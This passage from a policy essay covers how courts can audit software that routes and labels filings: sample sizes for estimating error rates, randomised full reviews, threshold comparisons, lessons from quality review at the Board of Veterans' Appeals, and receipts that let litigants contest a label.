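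Privacy is a more serious objection, because the log copies text from filings that may be confidential or that a judge may later seal. According to DC Courts, contracts should give the court ownership of all the data, forbid suppliers to train models on it without written permission, and deal with records that a judge seals or expunges after they have entered a data set. A court could also keep the extracted text only in the case file, under the same restrictions as the filing, and log a reference to it. This does not fully solve the problem in a court like Johnson County's, which may shred parents' answers about violence. Keeping the answers under seal for a limited time, for an auditor's use only, seems a reasonable compromise.

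The log should last at least as long as a defendant can ask the court to reopen a judgment.

### How many filings to check

In the hypothetical court with 100,000 filings a year, the middle threshold let the software accept 80,000 of them without review. Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the 80,000 at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct filings is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

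(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The clean sample is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 800 wrong filings a year. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

Rare errors take more checks to find. If a certain kind of mistake occurs once in 1,000 filings, it affects about 80 of the year's roughly 80,000 filings. The chance that n checks all miss it is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000.

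| Filings checked | Highest plausible error rate if none is wrong | Errors among 80,000 | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 800 | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 240 | 36 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 108 hours |

Staff time is again based on 2.15 minutes per filing. Even the largest sample is about 12 filings per working day, which would take less than half an hour. That is a modest addition to the 717 hours a year that court staff already spend on the filings the software passes to them.

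A sample that does contain errors also gives only a range for the true error rate. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 300 should contain about six errors, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With 60 errors in a sample of 3,000, the range narrows to between 1.5% and 2.5%.

Palm Beach County's staff already check far more filings than this. If the county chooses those filings at random and records the results, it could publish a precise error rate at little extra cost.

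An auditor can learn very little about small groups from a sample of all filings. Suppose the 80,000 filings include 400 requests to protect wages from a creditor, and the software gets 20% of them wrong. A random sample of 300 filings would contain one or two such requests, and quite possibly no errors. If the auditor instead samples 100 of the 400 requests, they will find about 20 errors, enough to make the problem obvious, in less than four hours.

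Self-represented litigants need their own sample for the same reason. Suppose they file 8,000 of the 80,000 documents, and the routing error rate is 8% for their filings and 1.3% for everyone else's. The overall rate is then 2%, which looks acceptable. A general sample of 300 would include about 30 of their filings, with an 8% chance that none of the 30 was misrouted. A separate sample of 300 of their filings would contain about 24 errors. To estimate the overall rate, the court has to weight each group's rate by the number of documents it files, because a simple average of 8% and 1.3% would be more than double the true rate.

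Auditors who sort the sample should not see the original label, because it could anchor their judgment. They will also make mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong on 60 of 3,000 filings, and the auditor sorts those 60 correctly but mislabels 1% of the rest. Their labels will differ on about 89 filings, and the auditor will be wrong on 29 of them. A third person should therefore settle these differences, which would take about three hours. Some filings will have no clear answer, as the law students' disagreements in the California audit suggest. The court should count these separately, as a sign that its categories need clearer definitions.

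### Measuring the effect on outcomes

A court can audit a sample of cases to measure how often labels are wrong, but to measure how often labels change who wins, it has to compare similar cases that took different routes. The most reliable way to do this is to choose the route at random for a small share of cases.

In the earlier example of the selective labels problem, the court could not tell whether about five or about 160 of the 800 requests sent for a summary check were defective. If the court sends a random 80 of the 800 to an attorney for full review, the attorney should find at most one defective request if the software sorts well, and about 15 if it sorts no better than chance. At 14 minutes per file, this review takes about 19 hours. The court can then estimate the effect of full review by comparing how often claimants lose among the 80 and among the other 720.

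The attorney should receive these 80 files mixed with the ones the software flagged, with nothing to distinguish them. Someone who knows that the software rated a file as routine may read it less carefully.

A court can defend using a lottery to choose cases for closer review when it adds scrutiny for some cases and takes none away from the others. It does not have the resources to review every file, so some rule has to select them, and courts already assign judges at random. A lottery is much harder to defend if the experiment withholds a protection. California requires courts to check debt buyers' documents in every case, so a court there could not skip the check for a random half. Once the extra reviews reveal a common defect, the court should look for it in the remaining files too.

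Where a lottery is unacceptable, a court can compare cases just above and just below a threshold. A letter that scores 0.899 is much like one that scores 0.901, but only the first goes to a clerk. Suppose 300 of 1,000 debt cases with a letter slightly below 0.90 end in default judgment, compared with 360 of 1,000 with a letter slightly above. Skipping the clerk's check probably caused the extra 60 judgments. The court can make this comparison using cases it has already handled if the log contains the score and the threshold that applied at the time.

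The comparison holds only near the threshold, so it can't show what happens to letters that the software misclassifies with a score of 0.99. It also fails if people can control which side of the threshold they fall on. A litigant can hardly adjust a classifier's score by a hundredth, but a lawyer in the Crown Court who wants a fixed trial date could estimate six days instead of five. Differences between cases on either side of that line may then come from differences between their lawyers.

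Sorting cases twice can also help to measure outcomes. The choice of sorter affects a case's route only when the two sorters disagree. For the cases on which they disagree, the court could pick a route at random, where its rules permit either one, and compare the results. This would limit the experiment to a few hundred debatable cases.

### When a trial changes the behaviour it measures

Experiments on whether people follow software can also give wrong answers. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial score described earlier, by showing it to one judge only in even-numbered cases. Comparing the odd and even cases gives the right answer only if a score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this assumption is doubtful.

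A judge's response to a risk score may depend on what the judge has seen in other cases. A judge who sees scores in only some cases may ignore them to treat everyone consistently, but might rely on them if they appeared in every case. A judge who receives many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to respond, and one who has seen the software make mistakes may stop trusting it.

The effect can be large. Suppose software recommends full review for 30% of claims, all of which a clerk would otherwise have passed without one. The clerk follows 40% of the recommendations if she sees them in half of her cases, and 60% if she sees them in all. A trial that shows them in half of her cases would find that the software raises the rate of full review by 12 percentage points. If the court then adopts the software for every case, the rate rises by 18 points, so even a properly randomised trial would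 miss a third of the increase. If the clerk instead tires of the recommendations as she sees more of them, the trial would overestimate the increase, because she would follow them less often once they appeared in every case.

Using the Dane County data, Raji and Liu simulated several judges who behave in these ways. Changing only how the cases with scores were spread among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. Raji and Liu wrote the rules the simulated judges followed, so the results show how misleading a trial could be but don't measure how misleading the real one was. The trial's researchers had tested whether cases influenced one another and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test kept the overall share of cases with scores constant, so it could not have detected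 an effect of that share.

One solution is to randomise clerks as well as cases, so that some clerks see suggestions in all their cases and others in none. But in an office with six clerks, the two groups may differ because one contains the most careful clerk. The clerks could swap groups after a month, although those who had used the software might keep the habits it taught them. This kind of trial therefore suits a state court system with hundreds of clerks better than a single courthouse. A small court can still run the audit sample and the random full reviews, which do not depend on comparing clerks.

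### What quality review has achieved

Finding errors does not guarantee that anyone will correct them. The first rigorous test of quality review in large-scale adjudication comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, an agency tribunal that hears disputes about veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

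*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals succeeded. The Board chose drafts for review at random, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain this result.

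Ho and colleagues blame the programme's design. The Board also used the reviews to calculate an "accuracy rate", which it reported to Congress, so every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports in *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that the attorneys counted errors very leniently and the reported rate stayed between 91% and 95%. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had marked as free of error, the higher court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

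Veterans with strong grounds are more likely to appeal, so that figure does not mean that three-quarters of all the approved decisions were wrong. Still, a thorough review seems unlikely to have missed so much. The reported rate also barely changed as the workload grew. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that the Board's output rose by 62% in one year, to 85,288 decisions in 2018, when the Board reported 94% accuracy.

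The study could have missed one benefit. If judges wrote all their decisions more carefully because any draft might be reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally, and the comparison would have shown no difference. But the high rate of successful appeals gives little reason to think this happened.

The Board's later reviews had similar faults. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that in the year to September 2022 reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions (8.1%) under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. Because this was a proper sample, it supports an estimate that between 1,620 and 2,220 of all 23,529 decisions under that system had errors. But the reviewers counted an error only if they considered it "undebatable" and both their chief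 and a majority of them agreed.

Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not check whether they had corrected the errors before the decisions went out. One official calculated each year's accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined. The most common error was sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily, which is a form of misrouting. Errors of jurisdiction fell from about 20% of the total to 4% in a year, and officials did not know why.

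A court can avoid most of these faults at little expense. Someone outside the office that runs the software should define what counts as an error and keep the raw results, and the log should show whether staff corrected each error the auditors found. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and call for outside oversight alongside internal review. David Ames used to run the Board's review office, so he knew the programme he was criticising well.

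Other examples are more encouraging, though none has been tested as rigorously. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) describes how the Social Security Administration samples benefit decisions at random and uses the results to plan training. New Jersey's Supreme Court reviewed its new procedure for eviction cases, concluded that the compulsory case management conferences were not working, and dropped them in 2023. This shows that a court can evaluate and change a pathway without waiting for an appeal.

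### Auditing judges' work

Engstrom and colleagues do not object in principle to auditing court staff or pathways. A supervisor who checks whether clerks follow the rules on default judgments does not interfere with judicial independence. But they argue that quality control cannot fully succeed unless it also covers judges. Their example is a self-help centre for tenants in Los Angeles, whose users were more likely than other tenants to feel badly prepared for their hearings. An audit of the centre's staff alone could not show whether the staff had given poor advice or the judges had departed from the law that the staff had correctly explained.

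Some audits of judges are straightforward. If the law forbids a default judgment without certain documents, an auditor can count how often judges enter one without them. Engstrom and colleagues cite a study of debt cases in Connecticut in which no claimant in the sample had met the documentation requirements.

Measurement can also distort judges' work. If a dashboard shows only how many cases each judge closes, judges have a reason to hurry. If it shows how often they override the software, they may start to agree with it. Court managers who choose the measures therefore gain some influence over decisions, and publishing the results before a judicial election would increase that influence. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, officials resisted even a study of whether judges decided similar cases consistently. GAO reports that they thought it would be inappropriate to force consistency on judges.

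The Board confuses measuring differences with eliminating them, but the concern about managers' influence is legitimate. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that courts keep results about individual judges confidential unless a lawmaker with authority over the courts decides otherwise, and that judges review one another instead of leaving the task to staff attorneys. Routing audits can avoid much of the problem by publishing error rates for each case type and each software version without naming judges, which would still show the public how well the sorting works.

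### Letting parties contest a label

An audit that finds a 2% error rate does not help a cardholder whose answer was misfiled. Marcus and colleagues argue that even excellent quality control cannot replace the chance to be heard. Standard forms, for example, help courts find the relevant facts but leave litigants less freedom to tell their story.

The simplest safeguard is to send a receipt for every filing that states in plain language how the court has recorded it, such as "We have recorded your letter as an answer to claim 4417, brought by this company against you." If the receipt instead says "general correspondence" or names an unfamiliar claimant, the person can spot the mistake without knowing court procedure. The receipt should offer a one-step way to report an error online, by phone or on a tear-off slip, since many of the people who most need it file on paper.

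A clerk who has not seen the software's score should then review the document again within, say, two working days. The court should not enter a default judgment before that review. If the clerk changes the label, the document should keep its original filing date, as corrected filings do in Florida. The log should record the complaint and the result, even if the clerk keeps the label.

This would take much less staff time than a right to a hearing. If each check took five minutes, Palm Beach County's staff would spend 10 hours a week on disputes, instead of the 60 in the earlier example. A defendant could abuse the system to delay a judgment, but only by two days, and the court could refuse repeat requests about the same document.

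A receipt does not help someone whose letter never reached the court's system or whose receipt was lost. Before entering a default judgment, the court could write to the defendant: "We have no answer from you. If you sent one, contact us by this date." At $1 a letter, a court with 10,000 default requests a year would spend $10,000. If the court found 50 misfiled answers this way, each would cost $200 to find, in cases worth about $2,200. The letters would not reach defendants whose address is wrong, so the court would still have to check that the claimant had served the papers properly.

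Some people will accept the label but object to the limits that come with it. The injured driver whose brakes failed may agree that her case is a motor accident claim and still need a second expert. A clerk cannot decide whether she needs one by rereading the complaint. Engstrom and colleagues consider pathways acceptable only if parties can argue that the limits make no sense for their case, and a judge has to hear that argument. The form for contesting a label should therefore include a separate question, such as "Do you need more time, evidence or a hearing than this track allows?", and anyone who answers yes should go before a judge.
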